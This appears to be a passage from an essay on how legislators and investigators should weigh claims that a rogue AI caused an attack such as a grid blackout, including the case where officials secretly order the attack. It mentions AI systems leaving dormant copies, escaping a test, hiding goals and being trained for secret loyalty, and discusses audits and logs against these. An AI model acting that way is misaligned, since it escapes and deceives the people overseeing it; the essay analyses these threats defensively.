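When the probability p that the claim is true is 1%, the harm a response prevents if the claim is true must be at least 99 times the harm it does if the claim is false. Isolating machines that appear infected could easily meet that standard, because it does little harm if the alarm is false. Giving one office indefinite control of every network might not, because a false claim would then lead to great harm to the country with no benefit.

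Gruetzemacher arranges possible responses to a hostile AI system in a similar order. The mildest are closer monitoring and isolating particular targets, followed by splitting up or shutting down networks. The most drastic is shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, which could cut off people on life support. Gruetzemacher calls verification crucial but leaves it out of the framework, arguing that a response should still work when verification goes badly. That is sensible for the mild measures but dangerous for the drastic ones, because a government that wrongly believed there was a rogue AI could cause a worse disaster than the one it feared.

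Gruetzemacher also warns that a contained AI system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and recommends eliminating the threat before lifting restrictions. This would be good advice in a real outbreak, but a dishonest government could use it to keep its powers indefinitely, because nobody can prove that no copy remains. A legislature could guard against this by setting an end date for the powers and requiring new evidence for each extension.

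One mistake could also destroy the public's trust in verifiers, and even a verifier whose probabilities are exactly right will eventually doubt a true claim. If 50 independent claims each have a 2% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If one does turn out to be true, a verifier who called all 50 impossible will look foolish. A verifier who published "2%" each time, with the date of the tests and the evidence that would change the estimate, will have a much better defence, although many people will still remember only that the experts doubted something true.

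Someone who wants to fake a rogue-AI event can use published test results to choose a believable claim. If the results show that AI systems can take over a weakly defended company but have never blacked out a grid, a liar can claim a company takeover. To reduce this risk, it makes more sense to keep some forensic details of an investigation private, so that a liar doesn't know which traces to forge, than to keep the test results secret. Defenders need the results, and a government would probably see them anyway. Believable lies also used to be fairly small, which limited the powers they could justify, but larger lies are becoming believable as AI systems improve.

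Many of the test results come from companies with an interest in them. A developer has a reason to choose tests its model does badly on if it wants to release the model, and to exaggerate the model's abilities if it wants customers or attention. Epoch AI describes sceptics who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the abilities of Mythos Preview, a model the company considered so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. If people blame a company's model for an attack, the company gains by saying the model couldn't have done it.

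Government testers don't fully solve this problem, because in the blackout example the government is making the claim. AISI is part of the British state, so its findings would be less reassuring if a British prime minister were asking for the powers. Results from before the event are safer, since nobody could have adjusted them to fit the story. Results from several countries are safer still, and anyone with suitable hardware can rerun a test on an open-weight model.

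Verifiers have biases too, especially if they already suspect a pretext. Barrett and colleagues recommend having a second team attack a safety case, and cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. In the blackout example, one team would argue that an AI system could have caused it and another would argue that none could, and both would need to finish before the vote.

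The legislators would then have to understand the result, which a polished document doesn't guarantee. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written paperwork are producing safety documents that nobody understands. They propose checking whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers. Even so, a legislator should be able to explain why the answer might be 10% instead of 1.5% before voting on it.

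### When the claimant ordered the attack

The hardest case is a real AI attack secretly ordered by the person who then asks for emergency powers. This is like Forethought's scenario, except that the person blames a rogue AI. The attack would pass the check at every link in the chain and fall within the physical limits. The power companies' logs would be genuine, and outside experts who examined them would truthfully confirm that an AI system broke in and shut down the grid.

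Better evidence of the attack does not help determine whether the system acted alone or somebody in the government ordered the attack. Suppose an investigator initially thinks the first explanation is three times as likely as the second. The logs are equally likely in either case, so the investigator's estimate that the system acted alone stays at 75%, however many logs they read. Rebuilding the incident would also help little, because a model that does harm without being asked may also do it on request.

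Evidence changes the odds only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Investigators might find, for example, that someone drafted the emergency decree the week before the blackout. If that is 20 times more likely when the government staged the attack than when the system acted alone, the odds that the system acted alone fall from 3 to 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15, or a probability of about 13%. Other useful evidence would include what instructions the system received, who could give it instructions, and who owned the computers it ran on.

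Capability results can help narrow down who could have ordered the attack. If any of a hundred freely available models could have caused the blackout, nearly anyone could have ordered it. If only one model in the world could have caused it, and a few senior officials control that model, there are few suspects, and the claimant is one of them. The more capability an attack required, the more closely investigators should look at the people with access to the best systems. Such access still doesn't prove that anyone ordered the attack, since an unreleased model can also escape from a test, as OpenAI's did.

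Even the record of instructions might be misleading, because an AI system trained to be secretly loyal to one person might need no written order on the day of the attack. Forethought warns that a developer could train such a system, and notes that researchers have already built simple models that hide their goals until they can act on them. To find secret loyalties, it recommends that independent auditors examine the model's training data and, ideally, the code that produced it. It also recommends that AI projects log internal use of their models and review the logs together with each user's role. Both safeguards have to be in place before the attack, and the officials who planned it might be able to disable them.

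The word "rogue" makes this kind of deception easier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls and cyber security, notes that public debate increasingly describes AI attacks in terms of the machine's intentions rather than its human owner's. It treats the Hugging Face intrusion as a failure of containment, which puts the attention back on the organisation that ran the models. After a blackout, it is also useful to ask who ran the AI. If the system that shut down the grid belonged to the government, either somebody there ordered the attack or the government failed to contain its own AI. It would not make sense in either case to give the same officials sole control of every data centre in the country.
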